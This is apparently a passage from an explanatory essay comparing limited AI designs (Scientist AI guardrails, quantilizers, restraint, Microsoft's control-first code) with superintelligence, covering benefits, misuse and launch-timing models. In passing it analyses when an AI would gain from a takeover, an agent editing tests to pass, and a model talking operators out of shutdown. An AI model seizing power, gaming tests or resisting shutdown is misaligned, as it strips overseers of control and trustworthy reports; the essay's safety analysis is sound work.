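People want AI to act and not only to predict, and a predictor can easily become part of an agent. A short program could list thousands of business plans, use the Predictor to forecast each plan's profit, and carry out the most profitable one. Although the Predictor would have no goals, the whole system would be a profit maximiser with unusually good forecasts.

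Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not rule out such uses. They want any agency to be in separate code that people can read and audit, with the Predictor checking each action for harm. They leave the safety of these agents to future work, along with deliberate misuse and interactions between Predictors.

Checking actions one at a time has the same weakness as using a quantilizer for many separate choices. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Suppose it allows any action that raises the log-odds of a catastrophe by 0.01, a relative increase of about 1% when the risk is small. If these increases add up, 1,000 actions raise a risk of one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to spread over its actions, but this requires working out how the risks of separate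 actions combine.

Doing nothing must also be safe. It usually is when a system withholds an answer, but an agent halfway through surgery or a change to a power grid can't simply stop. Someone has to design a safe fallback for each job.

LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, which gives it the money to test how much of this works. It plans to use its system first as a guardrail for other companies' agents, such as Anthropic's Claude. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* predicts the first working products in 2027. So far, LawZero's published research consists mainly of designs, arguments and experiments on existing language models.

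The Predictor would also need training from scratch on the new kind of data. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, think it will take substantial experiments to learn whether developers can combine Scientist AI with their usual methods.

### The argument for restraint

Some people think that AI should have goals, but only modest ones. They object to any goal that an AI can always fulfil better with more resources, such as maximising profit or spreading a set of values across the galaxy. Finding a cure for one disease is a more modest goal because the AI can finish it.

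The case for limiting how an AI pursues goals applies whether its values are good or bad. An AI whose goal grows with its resources always has a use for more power. If several such AIs compete, the most ambitious will probably gain the most, and one AI may end up imposing its values on everything. Those values might come from a few engineers, a dictator or the customers of a large company. Even if they came from a worldwide vote, an AI that pushed them to the extreme could turn small disagreements between people into enormous ones. Solving alignment would make this outcome easier to bring about, because whoever controlled the AI could impose their values more reliably.

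People may also be wrong about what is good. The economist Robin Hanson suggests we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't try to replace us with people more like themselves. Supporters of restraint would rather let values keep changing than make today's values permanent.

Modest goals should make an AI less dangerous because they give it less to gain from seizing resources. Suppose an AI is sure to get 10 units of resources if it behaves, or can try to seize a million units with a 1% chance of success and get nothing if it fails. If it wants as much as possible, it will make the attempt, which yields 10,000 units on average. But if it has no use for more than 10 units, a 1% chance of a million is worth no more to it than a 1% chance of 10, or 0.1 units on average, so it will behave.

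The result changes if a takeover is easy. Suppose people might shut the AI down, so that good behaviour gets it the 10 units only 90% of the time, while a takeover would succeed 95% of the time. The modest AI now expects 9 units from behaving and 9.5 from taking over. Modest goals therefore protect people best when a takeover would be risky for the AI, which it might not be for a superintelligence. An AI that was satisfied with a 90% chance of getting the 10 units would have no reason to take over, but also no reason not to.

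It is also hard to say which goals are restrained. Suppose one AI's job is to write a detailed plan to maximise profit, and another's is to carry out whatever plan it receives. Each job is finite, but together the two AIs maximise profit. A rule about goals, like a limit on abilities, therefore has to apply to the whole system.

### Putting control before the task

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models. THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing a task. The draft requires models to let people shut them down, and to leave a task unfinished if they can complete it only by getting round a rule.

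Suppose a coding agent can make its software pass the tests only by editing the tests. A model that followed the code of conduct would report that it had failed. A strict ranking also differs from a penalty like λ, because a valuable enough task can outweigh a penalty but not a priority that always comes first.

The code limits how models pursue goals without trying to keep them weak. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft concerns human control over superintelligence and should guide Microsoft's models from 2027. Microsoft has not yet used it in training. When it does, it will face the usual problem that visible behaviour may not show whether a model has learned to respect human control or only to appear to when someone is checking. The ranking also leaves hard cases open. For example, a model that talks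 its operators out of shutting it down has obeyed every order but still weakened their control.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it offers | What it depends on | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | A proven limit on expected harm compared with trusted plans | Trusted plans that are almost never catastrophic, and a small number of choices | Theory, though similar methods are common |
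| Low-impact or task-directed AI | A preference for plans with small effects | A measure of impact that dangerous plans can't evade | Mostly theory and tests in small simulated worlds |
| Scientist AI's Predictor | A limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor | Dangerous Predictors being rare, training not favouring them, and good estimates of harm | Theory, with first products due in 2027 |
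| Restraint | Less reason for an AI to seize power | A way to instil modest goals, and takeovers being difficult | A principle without a detailed design |
| Microsoft's code | A clear order of priorities | Training that makes models follow it | A draft |

Of the designs here, the quantilizer has the clearest guarantee, and the only one that doesn't require anyone to define harm or impact. It is also the least ambitious, because its guarantee weakens as its actions depart from what people already do. The Predictor could be far more capable, but its guarantee depends on two numbers that nobody can calculate.

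Developers could combine several designs. Dung and Mai point out that if ten safety methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion times. If they all fail for the same reason, the chance is still 10%. A system that used the Predictor both to measure impact and to run the guardrail would be closer to the second case, because any harm the Predictor missed would get past both checks. Adding a quantilizer would help more, because it doesn't use the Predictor's estimates of harm and would rarely choose a plan that people rarely choose.

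## What would limited AI deliver, and which dangers would remain?

People who favour limited AI often claim that it would deliver most of the benefits of superintelligence. The Bounded AI conjecture is one version of this claim. Whether the claim is true depends partly on which benefits people count. Limited AI might provide a large share of the cures, cheap energy and relief from tedious work that people hope for, but it would probably contribute much less to settling other galaxies.

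The evidence is better for the nearer benefits, because doctors and scientists already use narrow systems and can compare them with general models. When a general model succeeds at a task, it helps to ask whether a narrow system could have done it and whether the model needed to act on its own.

### What narrow systems have achieved

Biologists tried for about fifty years to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 contest, teams predicted protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), against 2.8 for the next best method. Google DeepMind has since released AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

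AlphaFold could learn to predict protein structures because biologists had spent decades measuring well over 100,000 of them and storing the results in a public database. Few other fields have anything similar, so developers may not be able to build an equally good narrow system for, say, economics.

The best evidence that narrow AI helps patients comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other, software scored each X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms.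 Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

We can't tell from these results whether fewer women will die. Finding a slow-growing cancer earlier may make no difference to the patient, so the researchers also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which tend to be more aggressive. These were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

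### What general models add

General models have begun to compete with specialist ones at designing proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described an experiment in which GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets. Proteins like these could become drugs. For one target, the model suggested ways its protein might fit together with the target protein, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes. Specialist models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test.

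GPT-6 produced some designs that worked for each of the five targets. Overall, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their target, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist model, reported a 19% success rate. GPT-6 did better when it redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), where 128 of 182 new sequences worked. An unreleased OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion on a computer test of protein design, by 43.7% to 27.8%, but nobody has yet confirmed those designs in a laboratory.

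In August, Anthropic's Claude had a higher success rate, roughly 22% to 35%, and produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets. Horsman (2026) explains in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude did this by running the specialist models that protein designers already use. Anthropic gave it about 30,000 tokens of instructions on which tools to use and when, and how to filter the results. The work took 12,500 hours of computing on H100 chips, and Horsman guesses that the laboratory tests cost more than $100,000.

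The targets and laboratories differed, so these percentages don't rank the systems reliably. They do suggest that narrow models could have achieved most of these results, since even the experiments with general models used narrow ones for much of the work. A protein engineer could have run the same tools as Claude, but Claude's autonomy saved expert labour and let people without the training use them. Specialist models are also improving. In October, UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced an open-source model that outperforms its predecessors on difficult design problems.

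The case for general AI is stronger in medical diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system uses general language models to simulate a panel of doctors. It asks about the patient's history, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as the results come in. Earlier medical AI usually examined all the information at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

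Microsoft tested its AI diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on more typical emergency department cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

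On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The doctors worked alone, but a real patient with a baffling illness would probably see several specialists. The cases were also simulations, so the scores are weaker evidence of benefit to patients than the Swedish trial. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

Most of the system's skill seems to come from the general models inside it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early report on the project, found that Microsoft's method of organising the work raised the accuracy of models from various companies by 11 percentage points on average. A model trained only on medicine might do as well, but nobody has shown this. The system needs little autonomy, though, since a doctor could approve each test it orders in a few seconds.

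General models have their clearest lead in mathematics. In 2024 two narrow systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In 2026 OpenAI's general models solved a form of the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). No narrow prover had solved it, though one might have eventually.

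Many other proofs needed less autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that a later model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and solved or made progress on 372. Even the thousands of agents could in principle have worked on a sealed computer, because finding a proof requires no power over the outside world and a simple program can check the result. Mathematics is therefore unusually well suited to an AI that is very intelligent but has few ways to affect the world. Aguirre's rule would still forbid the agents if they were general, autonomous and more capable than human experts, so a world that followed it might have to do without their proof or wait longer for it.

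### Which benefits might need superintelligence?

The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that people would use superintelligence to reverse ageing and end hunger and poverty. Altman has written about fixing the climate, building a space colony and discovering all of physics. No existing system, narrow or general, is close to doing any of this.

Narrow AI has made some progress on parts of the ageing problem. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes how GPT-4b micro, a model specialised for proteins, redesigned proteins that turn ordinary cells back into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised the markers of this change more than 50-fold compared with the natural proteins, according to oskarpearson's *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model That Achieves 50x Improvement*. This is a long way from a treatment. Ageing also involves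 many interacting processes, which favours an AI that understands all of biology.

However, intelligence isn't the only thing that limits medical progress. Suppose a new drug takes four years of research and six years of trials. A limited AI that made the research ten times faster would cut the total from 10 years to 6.4. A superintelligence that made it a thousand times faster would cut the total to just over 6, so the limited AI would provide about 90% of the saving.

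A superintelligence could add much more if it also chose better drugs. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments. Limited AI might also improve the success rate, but nobody knows by how much.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a sceptical philosophy essay, argues that climate change and poverty, by contrast, persist partly because solving them would require many people to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and a superintelligence may find none because none may exist. This argument is weaker where technology reduces the need for cooperation. For example, if clean power is cheaper than coal, an electricity company has a selfish reason to switch. But limited AI may be enough to help engineers make clean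 power cheaper.

The essay also argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy, so an AI that solves problems beyond human ability must be free to set its own goals. If this is right, people can't have the largest benefits without the danger. The mathematical results of 2026 are some evidence against the argument, because the AI found proofs that people had failed to find, even though people chose the problems. But a proof is an unusually clear target, and an AI that had to work out what counts as a cure for ageing would need to make many more decisions for itself.

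The prospect of rapid progress across all of science is probably the best argument for going beyond narrow AI. Many discoveries combine ideas from distant fields, and people using narrow systems would have to notice the connections themselves. Developers would also have to build a separate system for each field, including fields with little data. But this is mainly an argument for general AI, which need not be superintelligent or run its own experiments. A general model that suggested research for people to carry out might provide much of the benefit, though only as fast as people could do the work.

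### Weapons and cyberattacks

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the dangers of AI by cause. People may misuse it, an AI may pursue goals that nobody intended, or the way society uses AI may cause harm even though no single system misbehaves. Limiting each system's capabilities helps most against unintended goals, since a weak AI can do little harm even if its goals are bad.

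Misuse would remain a danger with limited AI, because a tool can be dangerous without being good at anything else. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* notes that an expert who wanted to create a new biological weapon would need only a model with strong biological abilities. Large cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. The article also warns about abilities that seem harmless, citing GPT-4o's sycophancy, which may have contributed to several suicides.

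Limits on general models would still give some protection against biological weapons, though they would do more to stop beginners than experts. A beginner needs help with many tasks, such as understanding the literature and correcting mistakes, and a general model can help with all of them. An expert already has most of these skills and may need only a specialist tool.

A rule that covered only the specialist tools wouldn't be enough either. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the filters for dangerous biological questions switched off. It found that the model was very good at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design workflows (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). If a government banned a specialist tool, someone with access to such a model might be able to rebuild it. Anyone who wants to limit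 biological misuse therefore has to watch general-purpose models as well as specialist tools, along with the laboratories and companies that supply materials.

Cyberattacks show how much harm people can do with models well behind the best. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7 a day in the spring. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but they haven't established how many.

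A ban on building anything stronger than today's best models wouldn't have prevented these attacks, because the cheap models were already in circulation. The British agency said the attacks used familiar methods, only faster and more persistently, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

A ban could prevent worse cyberattacks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the company's newest leading model, Astra, has reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its own safety framework. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software faults into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also expects the model to help defenders find and repair faults. A ban that stopped AI progress before Astra would have kept the model from both attackers and defenders. Defenders can gain more from a strong model if they get it first and repair their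 software before attackers have anything similar. Slow installation of repairs, which is common in hospitals and small businesses, reduces that gain.

### Concentration of power

Limiting what each AI system can do does not limit how many systems one person or company may control. A million AIs, each no cleverer than a competent official, could run a large government.

People who try to seize power have usually needed many others to obey them. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may leak a plan or ignore an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could avoid this problem by replacing those people with AI that is loyal only to them. The AI would have to be good enough to do those jobs, but it would not need to be superintelligent.

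Limiting AI still removes the most extreme version of the danger, in which one organisation controls a superintelligence and nobody else can resist it. Rivals with similar limited systems could oppose one another, as armed forces do now. But this does little to protect the citizens of a dictatorship if only their government has an AI police force. Protecting them would require rules about who controls the systems, such as a requirement that police and military AI obey the courts. A limit on AI could even increase the danger if it left a few licensed companies in charge of the most capable systems the law allowed.

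### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control of the future without anyone seizing it. In its account, economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to treat people well.

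An example with invented numbers shows how a government's incentives might change. Suppose a self-interested ruler collects 100 units of tax, 80 from people's work and 20 from machines. Schools and hospitals cost 30 units. Without them, people would produce half as much, so the ruler funds them because closing them would lose 40 units of tax to save 30. Once machines do most of the work and people contribute only 20 of the 100 units, closing the schools and hospitals would lose 10 units and save 30. The ruler can come to have this incentive without anyone's values changing or any AI disobeying an order.

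Each loss of influence can also cause others. Companies that earn money from AI can spend it on lobbying for rules that favour AI, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue have reason to adopt such rules. People deciding whether to object may rely on AI for news and advice. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could end in an existential catastrophe even if AI abilities grow slowly and no AI tries to take power.

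People in democracies can vote, and strong institutions seem to help protect them even when the country's wealth depends on few workers. Norway earns a great deal from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and still provides good schools and hospitals. It was a stable democracy before it found the oil, whereas many other oil-rich countries are dictatorships. But Norway's government still needs people to staff its offices, police and army, so we can't infer from its example whether strong institutions would survive if people became unnecessary almost everywhere.

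A limit on AI would help if it left enough important work to people. The strict version of the limited goal would do this, because it rules out AI that would transform the world, as replacing most human work would. Under the looser version, narrow systems could still take over driving, accounting, diagnosis and thousands of other jobs one by one, until people had as little bargaining power as they would beside a single general AI. Taxes on AI, wider ownership of it, or laws that reserve certain decisions for people could reduce this danger without limiting what any system can do.

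### Dangers that stronger AI might prevent

Limited AI would also leave people with less help against dangers from sources other than AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century at about 1 in 30, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. These are rough personal estimates, but they suggest that help against engineered diseases would be especially valuable.

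A superintelligence might design a treatment for a new virus within hours, but testing and manufacturing it could still take months. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it about eleven months later, after trials and while factories were still increasing production. Limited AI could shorten this delay by helping to plan trials, run factories and detect outbreaks earlier. A superintelligence would probably do more, for instance by inventing cheap ways to clean the air in buildings so that fewer viruses spread.

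The size of the loss depends on how much protection limited AI provides. If it cut the risk from Ord's 1 in 30 to 1 in 60, while a beneficial superintelligence would have cut it to 1 in 300, giving up the superintelligence would add about 1.3 percentage points of risk. But limited AI could help attackers more than defenders. If it doubled the risk to 1 in 15, the extra risk would be about 6.3 points. Controlling dangerous biological tools and screening orders for synthetic DNA would therefore make limited AI a safer goal without making any AI less capable.

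## When is superintelligence worth the risk, and when is it better to wait?

The choice between limited AI and beneficial superintelligence depends on how likely an attempt at superintelligence is to succeed and how good or bad each outcome would be. In a simple model, a superintelligence that makes the future extremely good is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and lasting limited AI is worth 0.3. A value of 0.3 means that lasting limited AI is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the extremely good future and a 70% chance of extinction.

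Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. Most failures end in extinction, but a tenth of them are near misses, which are worse than extinction and worth −k. The attempt is then worth

$$0.8\times 1\;-\;0.2\times 0.1\times k\;=\;0.8-0.02k$$

| Badness of a near miss (*k*) | Value of the attempt | Value of limited AI if the limit lasts | Value of limited AI if the limit holds half the time |
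|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 32.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 50 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

If the limit is sure to last, the two goals tie when k is 25. If the limit fails half the time and extinction follows, as in the last column, they tie when k is 32.5.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the result is as sensitive to the chance of success as it is to k. If k is 10, the attempt beats lasting limited AI only if its chance of success is at least 65%. At 50%, which is the highest chance Paul Christiano gives any single current approach, the attempt would be worth nothing.

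### What a permanent limit would give up

Some supporters of the ambitious goal think 0.3 is far too high. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling the stars. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If people could also live as simulated minds on computers powered by stars, the loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives per second.

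Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor building superintelligence as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny share of what they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

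A century-long limit on AI would use up one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. A permanent limit could lose nearly all of that future, if people never managed to settle other galaxies without superintelligence. Astronomical waste is therefore a strong argument against a permanent limit but a very weak one against a limit of a hundred years.

A large future can also fall far short of its potential. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people who have ended war and restored nature. They argue that even this world could miss most of the achievable value because of mistakes its inhabitants might never notice, such as mistreating digital minds or misunderstanding what makes a life go well.

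MacAskill and Moorhouse explain this by suggesting that the value of a future may be the product of several factors instead of their sum. If a future scores 0.8 on each of five factors, its value is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If it scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth, its value is 0.1. When they draw five factors at random between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5, but the average value of the future is about 0.03.

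Scale can matter even more if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value, and limited AI that kept people in the solar system would be worth almost nothing. The view also implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this can seem fanatical. They also consider views that put an upper limit on value, but find that a near-best future is hard to achieve on most of those too.

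One critic objects in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. This matters a great deal here because near misses are worse than nothing. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value must be barren, since it could be much better than the present world.

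The argument also makes the ambitious goal look harder. A superintelligence that did exactly what people asked might produce only the common-sense utopia. If that is worth 0.33, attempting superintelligence in the model is worth at most 0.8 × 0.33, or about 0.26, which is less than the 0.3 assigned to limited AI. Aiming carefully could help. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers design for flight. But people need time to work out what to aim for, and temporarily limiting AI would give them some.

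### How much risk is wealth worth?

Most people care more about their own lives and their children's than about distant galaxies. Superintelligence could make them richer and extend their lives, but these two benefits justify very different amounts of risk.

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Society can use the AI for as long as it likes and then stop. It should carry on while

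$$\frac{g}{\delta}\;>\;v(c)$$

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, g/δ is 10 and using the AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so v rises until it reaches 10 and they should stop.

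How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, however much consumption grows.

| Yearly risk | γ | Years of use | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
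| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | None | 0% |

Jones made up the two levels of yearly risk to show how much the answer depends on them. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% cuts the years of use from forty to zero, because g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6.

The ceiling on well-being also limits the risk worth taking for unlimited wealth. With γ at 2 and the other figures unchanged, well-being is 6 today and could never exceed 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore justify a single gamble only if the chance of extinction was below one in seven, or about 14%.

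Jones finds one important exception, which is when AI also helps people live longer. People might then reasonably accept a large risk of extinction, because they would be risking their lives for longer lives, and extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money.

### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026) develops this exception in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the one some writers make to Russian roulette. The patient might die during surgery, but without it the disease will probably be fatal anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

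This paper is only about people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

which is true for any x below about 97%.

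The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400 years of remaining life. If a successful superintelligence extended remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom considers discounting future years at 3% annually in his later models, and applying that rate here lowers the highest acceptable risk to about 44%.

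The 97% figure also doesn't imply that people should accept so much risk today, because it comes from comparing an immediate launch of superintelligence with never launching one. A patient who could have a safer operation next year should compare having the operation today with having it then.

### How long should people now alive wait?

Bostrom next lets people wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous. Each year of waiting costs lives, since people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year before superintelligence but only m₁, about 0.07%, after a successful launch. If research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a continuous rate r, his formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

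$$P^{*}=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, P\* is about 19%. The table shows how long people should wait in other cases.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
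| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People should often launch superintelligence early if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. The best wait tends to be longest when research moves at a moderate pace. But if the risk is extremely high and research makes almost no progress, they should never launch.

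Other changes to the model move the launch date earlier or later. Discounting future years usually favours waiting, as does giving less weight to the thousandth year of a life than to the fiftieth. Launching earlier makes more sense if superintelligence would also make life much better, or if society gives extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait.

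Bostrom's most detailed version allows the pace of safety research to vary. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with their work, so he expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of slower but still fast progress. He concludes that it is usually best to pause after AGI is built, for a few months or years, before full deployment. It can even be worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach this productive period sooner.

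The length of the pause should also depend on evidence. In a version with safety tests, people launch sooner if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests are useful only if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on the results.

The case for moving quickly would be much weaker if people could stop ageing without superintelligence. If medicine were going to cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years for superintelligence might lead to no more deaths than waiting ten years would now. Limited AI that led to such treatments would therefore make it sensible to delay superintelligence for much longer.

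### Objections to Bostrom's argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is shocked that Bostrom would write a paper that counts only people alive today, after his earlier work did so much to make people care about the far future. Bostrom's paper states this restriction openly, but Häggström thinks the restriction lets Bostrom encourage recklessness while denying that he recommends it.

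Häggström also objects that the calculation measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. The paper also doesn't discuss consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to approve before anyone builds a superintelligence, though he doesn't demand that everyone agree.

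Other critics raised similar points when Bostrom posted the paper to an online forum. They said that parents want their children to outlive them, and that many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Bostrom replied that he sees the paper's perspective as one element of a more plausible moral view, and would not endorse it as a complete one. He thinks philosophers can usefully study that element separately. He agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but said that concern for elderly parents favours hurrying.

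A little concern for later generations makes the wait much longer. One commenter changed the model so that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, this change extends the wait from 9 years to almost 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Another critic focused on a footnote in which Bostrom lets the catastrophe risk represent the expected share of people who die. By that measure, killing 97% of humanity for certain would be an improvement if the other 3% then lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Few people would accept this. An average does not show how a benefit is shared, and the assumption that superintelligence would extend everyone's life may be wrong if a few people control it.

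The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome, though several critics feared permanent servitude or torture more. If a tenth of failures were near misses of this kind, each ten times as bad as a success is good, the highest risk worth accepting would fall from 97% to 49% in the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it.

Finally, critics complained that Bostrom hadn't estimated the chance of extending life by other means, such as better medicine or preserving people's brains until someone can revive them. He answered that progress on either would help make a longer wait worthwhile, but he doubted that many people would choose preservation and noted that anti-ageing research has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might accelerate that research, which he considers another reason to pause late instead of now.

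This exchange leaves the calculation intact but makes it much less useful as a guide to policy. The calculation shows that an elderly person who cares about no one else could reasonably accept a very high risk, but not that a society should.

### Temporary and permanent limits

The opening model offered only two choices, an attempt now or limited AI for ever. Waiting and trying later can be better than both.

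Suppose people limit AI for 20 years and safety research raises the chance of success from 80% to 95%. If the chance that some other disaster destroys civilisation is 0.2% each year, civilisation has a 96% chance of surviving to make the attempt. With k at 10, waiting is worth 0.96 × (0.95 − 0.05), or about 0.86, compared with 0.6 for trying now. With k at 50, waiting is worth about 0.67, compared with −0.2 for trying now. In both cases, waiting is worth well over the 0.3 for a permanent limit.

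A small improvement in safety can justify waiting. With k at 10, waiting 20 years breaks even when the chance of success rises from 80% to a little over 81%. If research achieved less than that, the added safety wouldn't make up for two more decades of exposure to other dangers.

A temporary limit could also become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who plans to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Whoever controls the launch might likewise postpone it each time the date approached. With k at 10, the 20-year plan is still better than an immediate attempt unless the limit has more than about a 47% chance of becoming permanent.

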